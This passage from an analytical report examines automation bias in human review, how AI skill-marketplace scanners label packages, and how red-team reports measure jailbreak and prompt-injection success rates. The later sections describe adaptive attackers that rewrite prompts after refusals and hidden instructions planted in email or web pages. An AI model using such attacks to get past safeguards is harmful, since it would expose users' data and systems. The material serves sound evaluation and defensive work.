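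False alarms can therefore lead to too little trust as well as too much. The students would have done better by simply following the signals. The same could happen to users of skill scanners. If one skill in 630 is malicious, fewer than 1% of the flags from the best marketplace scanner in the study by Yang and colleagues are right, but fewer than one in 10,000 of its clean results are wrong. People who see mostly false alarms may learn to ignore the flags and discount the clean results too.

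A vendor can also gain trust by making its scanner less sensitive. Xiong and Zhang compared two scanners, one with 22% sensitivity and one with 61%. The less sensitive scanner raises fewer false alarms, and at a base rate of 5%, about 19% of its flags are correct, compared with 14% for the other. Users who judge the scanners by their alarms could therefore prefer the less sensitive one, even though its clean results are wrong more often, as the previous section showed.

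Professionals respond to the quality of alarms too. When 122 airport security screeners examined X-ray images of cabin baggage with automatic explosives detection, their compliance depended on how often the alarms were right (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020). Besides grading alarms by severity, a designer can let people see the data behind each one. People who can see the data tend to check doubtful alarms instead of ignoring them.

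### How far the simulator results apply

A developer who sees hundreds of scan results between other tasks, or an employee who approves an AI agent's actions all day, is in much the same position as the participants in the flight simulator. The monitoring experiments are weak evidence about a board that reads one audit before a product launch, because the board has no long run of uneventful passes to get used to and can set aside time for the document. Directors may still over-trust the audit, but probably because they defer to the auditor or cannot check the work themselves.

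In some respects, a scan result may discourage checking more than a cockpit display does. A pilot can check many automated systems by looking at a gauge, but checking a scanner means reading the package. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. A developer whose passwords leak may also never learn which package leaked them, and so not learn to distrust the scanner that passed it.

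However, laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine asked online workers questions in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three gave experts a task from their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also gave experts tasks that suited them.

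### Experiments with AI advice

Even so, wrong advice can badly mislead experts on a familiar task. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

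| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right after an incorrect suggestion. The researchers invented the suggestions, and 30% of those after the first ten were wrong, so the figures don't show how often radiologists make mistakes with a real product. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy below the baseline.

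Code review is closer to a safety assessment, because the reviewer has to find faults that an automated check missed. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues asked 29 developers to review small programs containing faults the researchers had inserted. The developers wrote 72 reviews, a third of them without help. Another third started from a review by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and the rest started from a complete list of the inserted faults, which the developers believed an AI had produced.

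Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly stayed on the lines it had commented on. They added very little to what it had found. GPT-4 had found 42% of the inserted faults on average, and the finished reviews contained a median of 50%, the same as when developers worked alone. If the developers had searched as well as they did alone, and their finds had been independent of GPT-4's, together they would have found about 71%. That estimate is optimistic because some faults are easy for both to find.

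Reviewers given the AI review saved no time and were no more confident in their reviews. The AI review seems to have changed where they looked rather than how hard they worked, as if they took a line without a comment to have passed. One serious fault that GPT-4 missed made a program use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

Tufano and colleagues caution that their sample of 24 reviews per condition may be too small. Current models are also far better than GPT-4 at finding faults. A clean review from a better model is stronger evidence that there are no faults, but the human reviewer also sees fewer of the misses that might keep them alert.

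Later work on AI coding tools describes a similar problem but does not establish how large it is. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests AI code reviewers, cites the experiment by Tufano and colleagues as a reason for caution. It also cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests (proposed changes to a program), in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant. Pull requests also took longer to close on average.

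In preliminary research for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants often decided whether to look further based on whether the result worked. They said a failure could "snap" them back into active checking. A program that secretly copies private files can seem to its user to work perfectly, so no failure prompts the user to check.

### Which countermeasures worked

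Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested several influences on how carefully people check AI output. Their 2,784 online participants each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and decided whether the figure was right. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

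Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the others. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win.

Half of the participants saw the AI get the first three figures wrong, but this did not make them more careful afterwards either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, says that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour, so the question remains open. The ten tables took about nine minutes on average, while complacency took about 20 minutes to appear in the flight simulator.

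Participants did reject fewer figures when rejecting one took more effort. The half who had to supply the right figure with each rejection let more errors through than those who only had to click "incorrect". They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. In a safety check, a missed fault usually does more harm than a false alarm, so the extra missed errors could outweigh that small gain. A company that wants its staff to question a scanner's passes should make it as easy to hold a package back as to approve it.

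Participants with a favourable attitude to AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. A human check after an automated pass may therefore catch obvious slips but miss faults that take expertise to recognise.

Giving reasons for an AI's output does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Disclosing AI use may not make people more careful either. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), participants reviewed four pieces of code under randomly assigned labels. Labels showing the author's seniority biased their ratings, but labels showing whether the author had used AI did not.

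The strongest experimental evidence for a countermeasure is still the 1993 result, in which people with a single task caught nearly all the failures. It suggests setting aside time only for checking. The benefit of varying reliability is harder to use, since nobody should make a scanner worse on purpose. A security team could instead plant harmless test packages that the scanner is known to miss and see whether the reviewers find them.

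Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers finish their own review before they see the automated one. This would stop the AI's comments from steering the search, but it would not save time, and their experiment did not test it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted work, having them practise regularly without AI, and keeping those who benefit from an approval out of the checking. There is still little evidence for such measures in software review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which surveyed reviewers about AI-written code, calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias and fatigue. It also calls for research into which evidence, such as validation logs or records of where the code came from, improves a review.

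## Binary labels and security scanners

A security scanner collects observations about a package and reduces them to a label such as "safe" or "flagged". Its designers have to decide how serious a problem must be to change the label, and what to do with packages the scanner could not fully inspect. Two scanners can therefore find the same problem in a package and label it differently.

### How a scanner arrives at a label

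Antivirus engines compare files with signatures, which are records of known malware. Other scanners apply rules that search for suspicious patterns, such as code that reads a password and contacts the internet. Newer tools have a language model read the package and judge whether its behaviour fits its stated purpose. Scanners record each problem as a "finding", usually with a severity, and a blocking rule turns the findings into a label. Yang and colleagues describe the rules of several skill scanners.

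| Scanner | How it finds problems | When it blocks a skill |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | Fixed rules | The findings add up to "malicious" rather than "suspicious" or "clean" |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Fixed rules, with or without a language model | Any one finding is high or critical |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Fixed rules, with or without a language model | The severity scores reach a set total, and count for more if the skill contains scripts |
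| skill-vetter, a community tool | An AI agent works through a checklist | The agent recommends against installing |

A skill with several medium findings passes Cisco's scanner but may fail NVIDIA's.

The scanners also use the language model differently. In Cisco's scanner, the model can add findings or raise their severity but cannot remove a finding that came from a rule. Adding the model therefore raised the share of harmless skills blocked from 12.0% to about 17%. In NVIDIA's scanner, the model also reviews the findings and discards those it cannot confirm. This lowered the false-alarm rate with two of the three models that Yang and colleagues tried, but with the third the rate rose from 17.3% to 22.2%.

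Yang and colleagues traced 1,243 misses in scanners that use a language model. In about three-quarters of them, the scanner had a relevant finding but dismissed it or rated it too low to block. A bare "pass" leaves out the low-rated findings, which might have made a user hesitate.

### Where unknown results go

Some scans crash, time out or skip a file that is too long. Others finish without a clear answer. If only two labels exist, somebody has to count these results as passes or flags.

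In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) ran a new scanner on 1,587 skills. Its language-model review left out 34 of them because their instructions exceeded the length limit. The scanner's report marks each review as skipped, complete or incomplete, so a reader can tell that the model did not review those 34. With a binary label, they could have looked the same as skills the model had read and found harmless.

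Researchers handle missing results in different ways. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc et al.) grouped failed, outdated and missing scans with clean ones when measuring how often scanners agree, which affected 1,813 skills for VirusTotal alone. *SkillScreen* (2026), which tests a screening model for skills, counts a missing score from an AI judge as a flag. Yang and colleagues left failed scans out of their error rates. One scanner failed on 53 of 886 malicious skills. Its sensitivity was 85.1% without those skills, but would have been 80.0% if they had counted as passes and 86.0% if they had counted as flags. A marketplace cannot leave such skills out, because it must either publish them or hold them back.

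Cisco's scanner treats an incomplete inspection as a high-severity finding and blocks the skill. It is reasonable to block a skill that the scanner couldn't fully inspect, but not to call it malicious. Yang and colleagues list such cases among the causes of false alarms.

Unclear results can matter even more than failed scans. Gandhi and colleagues tested SkillsGuard, a scanner that can rate a group of skills as "needs review", on 1,325 groups, about half of them risky. When they counted "needs review" as a pass, the scanner missed 25.3% of the risky groups and flagged 8.5% of the others. When they counted it as a flag, the scanner missed 0.7% of the risky groups but flagged 32.6% of the others.

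### Three scanners on ClawHub

ClawHub listed 65,175 skills on 22 June 2026. Xiong and Zhang collected the results of its three scanners: a language model, a rule-based code scanner and VirusTotal. They counted both "suspicious" and "malicious" as flagged. Of the listed skills, 61,990 had a usable result from all three scanners.

The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills, or 38%. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446. Most flags were also mild. The language model rated 22,862 skills "suspicious" and only one "malicious", so "flagged" covers very different degrees of concern.

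Disagreement does not show which scanner is right, so Xiong and Zhang compared the results with human judgement. They could use only skills whose current files exactly matched a copy archived in March, which left a pool of 276. From these they sampled 80 that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 that none had. Two experienced reviewers labelled every sampled skill without seeing the scan results, settled their differences by discussion, and flagged 69 of the 180. Xiong and Zhang weighted the sample so that the rates describe the whole pool.

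| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that the reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 81.28% | 67.40% |
| Rule-based code scanner | 21.67% | 95.38% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 50.74% |

Among the skills that no scanner flagged, 24.16% by weight, or about 37 of the 154 in the pool, still warranted review. The published rates imply that about 39% of the whole pool warranted review. Three clean results therefore lowered the chance that a skill warranted review from about 39% to 24%, a useful reduction but much smaller than most people would expect.

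Combining the scanners did not help much either. By the same figures, a marketplace that flagged every skill flagged by any of the three would have a sensitivity of about 65% and a specificity of about 69%. The language model alone had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 81%, so the other two scanners would add few correct flags and many false alarms. Xiong and Zhang conclude that neither one scanner nor a majority vote can replace independent checking.

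A flag from the reviewers meant only that a skill raised a concern worth human review, so these results do not mean that a quarter of unflagged skills are malicious. Other reviewers might also have used a different threshold. VirusTotal mainly scans for malware, so its sensitivity is low partly because it was measured on a broader task. The rates apply only to the 276 skills in the pool, all unchanged since March, and newer skills could have different rates.

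### What other comparisons found

Koc and colleagues found even less agreement in a snapshot of 67,453 ClawHub skills from 31 May. Only 0.69% of the skills were flagged by all three of their scanners. Any two scanners agreed on at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged.

They attribute much of this to the scanners' different jobs. VirusTotal checks files and web addresses against known threats, while SkillSpector assesses what a skill instructs an agent to do and what access it needs. One skill openly copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using the user's existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawHub's overall verdict was "clean". Koc and colleagues consider both results correct because the activity is risky but disclosed. Their study cannot show how often the scanners were right, because a language model produced the overall verdicts and the published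 data include no human labels.

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, Skills.sh. Of these skills, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five. Across Skills.sh and ClawHub, the share of skills flagged ranged from 3.79% to 41.93%, depending on the scanner and the marketplace.

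Many of these flags may be false alarms. For 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged, Holzbauer and colleagues had a language model read parts of the software project around each skill. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This evidence is limited because a harmless-looking project can contain a harmful skill. The human check was also limited, with two researchers examining only 18 of the projects and judging them all benign.

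Applying one label to a whole project makes false alarms more common. On Skills.sh, 19% of skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but 46% of projects contained at least one flagged skill. A project with many skills is more likely to get a bad label simply because any one of them can trigger it.

False alarms can dominate even a security scanner's most serious category. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a library of 163 skills for researchers, which they maintain and scan themselves. When they checked the 33 critical findings from a July scan, none held up, though they have an interest in their own library looking safe. An August scan reported 34 critical findings, which they had not yet checked. Of these, 28 came from three rules that flag a skill when it both reads a setting from the user's computer and contacts the internet. A skill that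 logs in to its own service with the user's key does both, and the maintainers had already identified this as a recurring false alarm.

Studies that measure both kinds of error show how differently scanners make the trade-off.

| Study | Scanner | Unsafe skills missed | Safe skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | ClawHub's own engine | 92.6% | 0% |
| Yang and colleagues | skill-vetter with the model Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |
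| Gandhi and colleagues | SkillSieve | 44.6% | 0.6% |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Their own scanner | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Cisco's skill-scanner, rules only | 97.5% | 1.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | SkillSpector, rules only | 100% | 0.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | SkillFortify | 74.7% | 49.9% |

The last three rows come from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*. They switched off SkillSpector's language model and gave the scanners only each skill's main instruction file, so these rates do not reflect the products' full capabilities. Detection rates also depend on the test collection. SkillSpector's rules caught none of the malicious skills in this test but 52.0% of those in the collection Yang and colleagues used. A vendor that publishes an error rate should therefore name the collection used to measure it.

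Vendors' own figures can look much better. According to *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), the security firm Snyk reports that its scanner catches 90–100% of malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 100 benign ones. Even if those 100 skills were a random sample, the method given earlier for clean test runs shows that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.0%.

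When choosing examples of harmless skills, Wang and colleagues did not accept a clean scan as sufficient evidence. They excluded skills with no better evidence from the main test.

### How the wording of a label affects readers

An experiment on COVID-19 antibody tests shows that a single word can change how people understand a result. Waller, Rubin and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunity Passports' for SARS-CoV-2*, asked 1,204 UK adults to imagine that a test had found antibodies in their blood. At the time, nobody knew how much protection antibodies gave or how long it lasted. The researchers randomly varied whether they called the test an "Immunity" or an "Antibody" test, and whether they called the result a "Passport", a "Certificate" or a "Test".

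When the description used "Immunity", 19.1% of participants thought a positive result meant they had no risk of catching the virus, compared with 9.8% when it used "Antibody". Every description stated that no test is 100% effective and that a positive result meant a lower risk, but this general caution did not prevent the misunderstanding.

"Passport" and "Certificate" had no significant effect compared with "Test", but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. A later section discusses certificates and seals for AI systems.

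The finding has other limits. The wording did not significantly change how participants rated their risk from 0 to 100, or whether they intended to wash their hands less or have more physical contact. Participants who believed they had no risk were more likely to plan to wash their hands less, but this association does not show that the belief caused the plan. Participants were also responding to an imaginary result.

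Labeling a scan result "Safe" is like labeling an antibody test result "Immunity", because both labels name the property people hope for rather than what the test detects. A scanner can detect known malware or a suspicious instruction, but it cannot observe safety. "Verified" is ambiguous because the marketplace may have verified the publisher's identity, the files or only the email address. "No known issues found" is a weaker claim, but it would also be true if nobody had looked. "VirusTotal found no known malware" is clearer because it specifies who looked and for what.

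This lesson is an inference from a health test, and even with the term "Antibody", about one person in ten still read the result as "no risk". Waller and colleagues cite earlier evidence from other testing programmes that stating the remaining risk in words and numbers reduces this mistake.

### When a binary label makes sense

The strongest practical argument for binary labels is that many decisions are binary. A user decides whether to install a skill, and a marketplace decides whether to publish it. If the scanner's maker does not set a threshold, each reader has to choose one, and most know less about the scanner than its maker does.

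Large marketplaces also cannot have people review every skill. Of the ClawHub skills visible in June, 26,229 dated from March alone, or about 850 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would have taken about 70 hours of work a day. Users have little other information, since Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment. A user comparing dozens of skills may read only a short label.

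An automated gate needs a rule that leads to an action, and its scanner must be accurate enough to justify that action. *SkillGate* (2026) tested a rule-based scanner that, at its best setting, flagged 261 of 1,500 harmless files. A gate that blocked every flagged file would have stopped 17.4% of the harmless ones. The paper concludes that such a scanner is unsuitable wherever false alarms disrupt developers' work.

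A scanner can also be reliable enough to act on when it flags a skill but not when it passes one. ClawHub's own engine flagged none of the 591 harmless skills in the study by Yang and colleagues, so blocking the skills it flags is reasonable. But it caught only 7.4% of the malicious skills, so a pass is very weak evidence that a skill is safe. A marketplace could use one scanner to block the clearest cases, require stronger evidence before approving anything automatically, and send the rest to human reviewers. Each skill would still be either approved or blocked, but the marketplace would not have to approve a skill just because the scanner didn't flag it.

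The main argument against a binary label is that it applies one threshold to readers with very different amounts to lose. Suppose a skill has a one in 1,000 chance of being malicious and would save its user £50 of work. If a malicious skill could cost the user £10,000, the expected loss is £10, so installing it is reasonable. If the skill will have access to a company's payroll and could cost £1 million, the expected loss is £1,000, far more than the £50 saved, and the same "safe" label would mislead the user.

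A binary label can also combine results that have different causes. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that a pass/fail label is useful when it follows a justified rule and the thing being measured is stable and suited to a threshold. Such a label is too coarse when the same result could have several explanations. For example, an AI agent may fail to carry out a harmful instruction because it refused or because it did not know how. Both count as a pass, but an agent that merely lacked the skill may carry out the instruction after its next upgrade.

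A binary label suits the question of whether a file matches known malware, because that question comes close to meeting Reynolds's condition. Whether a skill is safe to install depends on the user's data and the access they give the agent, so that question does not come close to meeting the condition. Graded alarms, which a later section covers, keep some of the information that a binary label discards.

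### Rules for writing a binary label

The label should name the check someone ran, rather than the property the reader hopes the item has. The replacements below are invented examples.

| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| "Safe" | "VirusTotal found no known malware" |
| "Verified" | "We confirmed the publisher's identity; we did not review the code" |
| "No known issues found" | "The code matched none of our rules; nobody reviewed the instructions" |
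| No label | "Not scanned: the file is too large" |

**Scanner labels should include a third value, "unknown".** It should apply whenever the scanner did not run, did not finish or could not reach an answer. The label should also give the reason, because a user can wait for a scan that is still running, but someone may need to inspect a file that the scanner cannot open. Xiong and Zhang recommend that registries treat missing or unreadable files as unresolved rather than clean and put them in a separate queue. An automated gate should hold an unknown item until someone resolves it.

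ClawHub's overall verdict can be "clean", "suspicious" or "malicious", but it has no "unknown" value for cases with too little evidence to judge. "Suspicious" doesn't cover those cases, because it means that the review found a reason for caution. In the data that Koc and colleagues published, 37.8% of skills were "suspicious" and 0.3% were "malicious". Adding failed scans to such a large "suspicious" group would make it even harder for users to see which warnings deserve attention.

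A middle value also helps only if the scanner uses it. Reynolds had AI judges grade 54 language model answers, 11 of which Reynolds had labelled partial successes. Across three judge models and two sets of conditions, no judge identified more than two of the 11, and one never used the label. The test was small, but designers of scanners that rely on a language model should check how often the model answers "unknown" when that is the correct answer.

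**The label should show the scanner's version and the date of the scan.** If the scanner uses a language model, the label should name that too. Using the same checklist, skill-vetter flagged 6.3% of harmless skills with Qwen3.6 and 30.8% with GPT-5.4.

Results can also change quickly. In data that Holzbauer and colleagues collected around March 2026, VirusTotal flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills that had a result. By the end of May, the share was 8% in data from Koc and colleagues. The scanner may not have changed, because ClawHub had grown several times larger in between and the two studies may have counted results differently. A user cannot tell from an undated label which period it comes from.

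The label should also identify which version of the item was scanned. Skills.sh, for instance, links to skills hosted on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the files can change after a scan. Kassis and colleagues publish the scanner's version, the language model and the date with their results. They rescan the whole library whenever the scanner or the model changes, and at least every thirty days.

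## Numeric scores and red-team reports

Red-team testers usually report their main result as an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that work. A rate is more informative than a pass label, but it depends heavily on the testers' methods. On the same tasks, one automated attacker succeeded in 9% of its attempts against a recent model, and a stronger one succeeded in 57%.

A rate is also hard to interpret when the report doesn't define what it counts. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new safeguard for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model blocks one known jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) "in over 99% of cases". A case could be a single message, in which case a persistent attacker may still get through, but the result is very strong if a case is a whole afternoon's work by one attacker.

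### How testers arrive at a rate

A model's red-team score depends on which attacks the testers choose. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) tried fixed templates, such as hiding a harmful request in a cipher or a role-play, about 50,000 times against each of several leading models. No more than 0.2% of these attempts succeeded. Nearly all the successful attacks came from an AI model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal, and it usually succeeded within one or two rewrites. A tester who used only templates would have given a near-perfect score to models that AI4I calls "reliably breakable".

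The choice of prompts can also make a model look worse. In one jailbreak test of GPT-5.2, an older model, OpenAI removed the examples that all its models had consistently handled safely. Removing such examples makes differences between models easier to see but raises the failure rate. If a model fails on 2 of 100 prompts and the testers drop 80 that every model passes, its failure rate rises from 2% to 10%.

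Someone then has to judge whether each attack worked. If hidden text tells an agent to send a file, a program can check whether the agent sent it. Harmful writing is harder to judge, and AI graders make mistakes. When one version of GPT-5.2 scored worse than its predecessor, OpenAI found that the grader had caused some of the apparent errors.

Finally, testers choose the denominator of an attack success rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results both per attempt and per task for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. In one test, the agent operated a computer through its screen, and an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 (0.07%), each in a different task. Five succeeded against Claude Opus 5 (0.18%), all in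 the same task. Fable 5.1 therefore looks safer than Opus 5 per attempt but less safe per task. Anthropic attributes the per-attempt difference to noise.

### From one attempt to many

Attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A success rate of 1% per attempt therefore gives an attacker a 63% chance over 100 attempts, since 1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63.

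| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are seldom independent. Suppose an attack always works on 1% of tasks and never works on the rest. The average success rate is 1%, but someone who makes 100 attempts at one randomly chosen task still has a 1% chance of succeeding. The formula therefore overstates the risk when some tasks are much harder to attack than others. A rate measured on first attempts understates the risk if the attacker learns from each refusal, because later attempts are more likely to succeed.

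The formula's estimates can be far from published results. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a screen without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, 25 of them would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. The actual figure after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, presumably because some tasks resisted every attack.

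The coding tests of Fable 5.1 show the same pattern. With safeguards on, an attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 tasks, and 2.05% of the attempts succeeded. According to Anthropic, the attacker succeeded at least once on 18 of the tasks. It would have done so on about 39 if every attempt had had the same independent chance of success.

Dependence can also be weak. On a set of attacks compiled by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.4% for one attempt to 4.8% for 15. The formula predicts about 5.8%. Testers should therefore measure the rate at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

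An attacker can also make one attempt against each of many victims, for example by sending the same email to 1,000 people whose agents read their mail. At a success rate of 0.1%, the email would compromise one agent on average. But if success depends almost entirely on the wording, most such emails would compromise nobody and about one in 1,000 would compromise every agent, so the average would be the same but the worst outcome would be much worse than if each attempt succeeded or failed independently.

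### Putting the same prompt to a model many times

A model may refuse a request once and comply the next time, even without an attacker who adapts. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Keita Broadwater compared a quick test with a repeated one. Both used the same 90 prompts, covering 18 risk categories, and the same four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B.

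The quick test took three answers to each prompt at temperature zero, the setting at which a model's answers vary least. The models' average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. The repeated test took 100 answers to each prompt at temperature zero, 50 at temperature 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Every model failed some of the time and had fewer failure-free prompts than in the quick test.

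The method partly explains that drop, because a prompt has more chances to produce a failure in 100 answers than in three. Taking more answers makes the estimate of a model's failure rate per answer less dependent on luck, but does not raise the expected rate itself. Broadwater's estimates settled after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. A higher temperature did not always increase the failure rate. GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8.

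The definition of failure strongly affected the comparison. An AI judge sorted 9,000 answers from each model, all generated at temperature zero, into categories such as harmful, not refused and gibberish. Broadwater then calculated failure rates under three definitions.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
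| All of these and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

A company worried about dangerous instructions may not care whether a model produces gibberish, but a hospital that needs a usable answer would. Since they could reasonably define failure differently, a report should give the rate for each category of failure and let readers add up the ones that concern them.

### What one system card includes and omits

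Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and upgraded the model in November, as described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The September card is unusually detailed about attacks. These are its results for Fable 5.1 with safeguards on:

| Test | Attempts per task | Successful attempts | Tasks with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
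| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Anthropic also gives the results without safeguards and describes the attackers. Gray Swan trained both coding attackers on the same 40 tasks it used for the test. Anthropic calls this "a deliberately permissive threat model", because real attackers usually don't know their target so well and risk being detected if they keep trying. The coding rates may therefore overstate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

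Which model looks more robust can depend on the attacker used in the test. Without safeguards, the older attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5. A buyer who had seen only the older attacker's results would have wrongly concluded that Opus 5 holds up better under a determined attack.

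According to the card, these rates also partly describe another model. A filter passes requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the older attacker and no safeguards against prompt injection, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% rate describes the combined system that customers use, which is what most buyers need to know. It would be misleading as a measure of Fable 5.1 alone, and it could change if Anthropic adjusted the filter.

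The attack tables have no margins of error, although Anthropic gives them elsewhere in the card. In a test of conversations about elections, for instance, the model responded appropriately 90% of the time, plus or minus 5 percentage points. The missing margins matter most for the best results. The formula for upper bounds given earlier shows that 0 successes in 110 browsing tasks is compatible with attacks succeeding in 2.7% of similar tasks, and that successes in 2 of 14 tasks in the screen tests are compatible with a rate of 39%.

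Testers had developed the browsing attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so the clean result is weak evidence that the newer safeguards would stop an attacker who adapts to them. OpenAI added a similar caution about its alignment tests to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, stating that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

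Anthropic is also less clear about what successful attacks did in the coding tests than in the browsing tests. For browsing, a program checked whether each attack had worked, and staff confirmed that all the successes were in low-severity scenarios. For coding, Anthropic does not describe who or what judged the attacks or the harm involved, so a reader cannot tell whether the successful attacks would have deleted a test file or leaked a company's passwords.

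### Composite safety scores

A score such as "Safety score: 92" has no unit or denominator, unlike an attack success rate, which might be measured in successful attacks per attempt. The score usually combines results from several tests, using weights that somebody chose. Two invented email assistants illustrate what can be lost in such a score. Each figure is the percentage of attacks that an assistant resisted, and the composite is the average of that assistant's figures.

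| Category | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for malware | 91 | 98 |
| Requests for help with fraud | 93 | 99 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 92 | 99 |
| Disclosing its own instructions | 94 | 100 |
| Hidden instructions in incoming email | 90 | 64 |
| Composite | 92 | 92 |

Hidden instructions succeed against assistant B 36% of the time and assistant A 10% of the time. For a company that lets the assistant read mail from strangers, that row matters more than all the others. Changing the weights alone can also change which assistant scores higher. B leads 93.0 to 91.8 if malware counts double, but A leads 91.7 to 87.3 if hidden instructions count double.

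A composite can also hide how a system achieved its score. The security company Reco gave Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly identical safety scores. But in its tests, Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, while Opus 4.8 did so 1% of the time and usually explained its refusals. An empty response may stop an attack just as well, but a user who gets one doesn't learn that a document contained hidden instructions.

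Averages of real attack rates need the same care. Of the Gray Swan attacks, 1.0% succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts. Anthropic also reports the rate by type of task: 4.1% for operating a screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for using other tools. Someone planning to let the model control a desktop should use the 4.1% rate.

### How readers understand margins of error

Adding a margin of error helps only if readers understand it. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) tested this in parallel trials in the United States and Norway, reported in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*. Each participant was randomly assigned one of six versions of a summary of a real study on whether wearing glasses reduces the chance of catching COVID-19. The versions described the certainty of the evidence in plain language, in the standard wording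 that medical reviewers use, or not at all, and either included or omitted a margin of error. The analysis covered 543 people in the United States and 452 in Norway.

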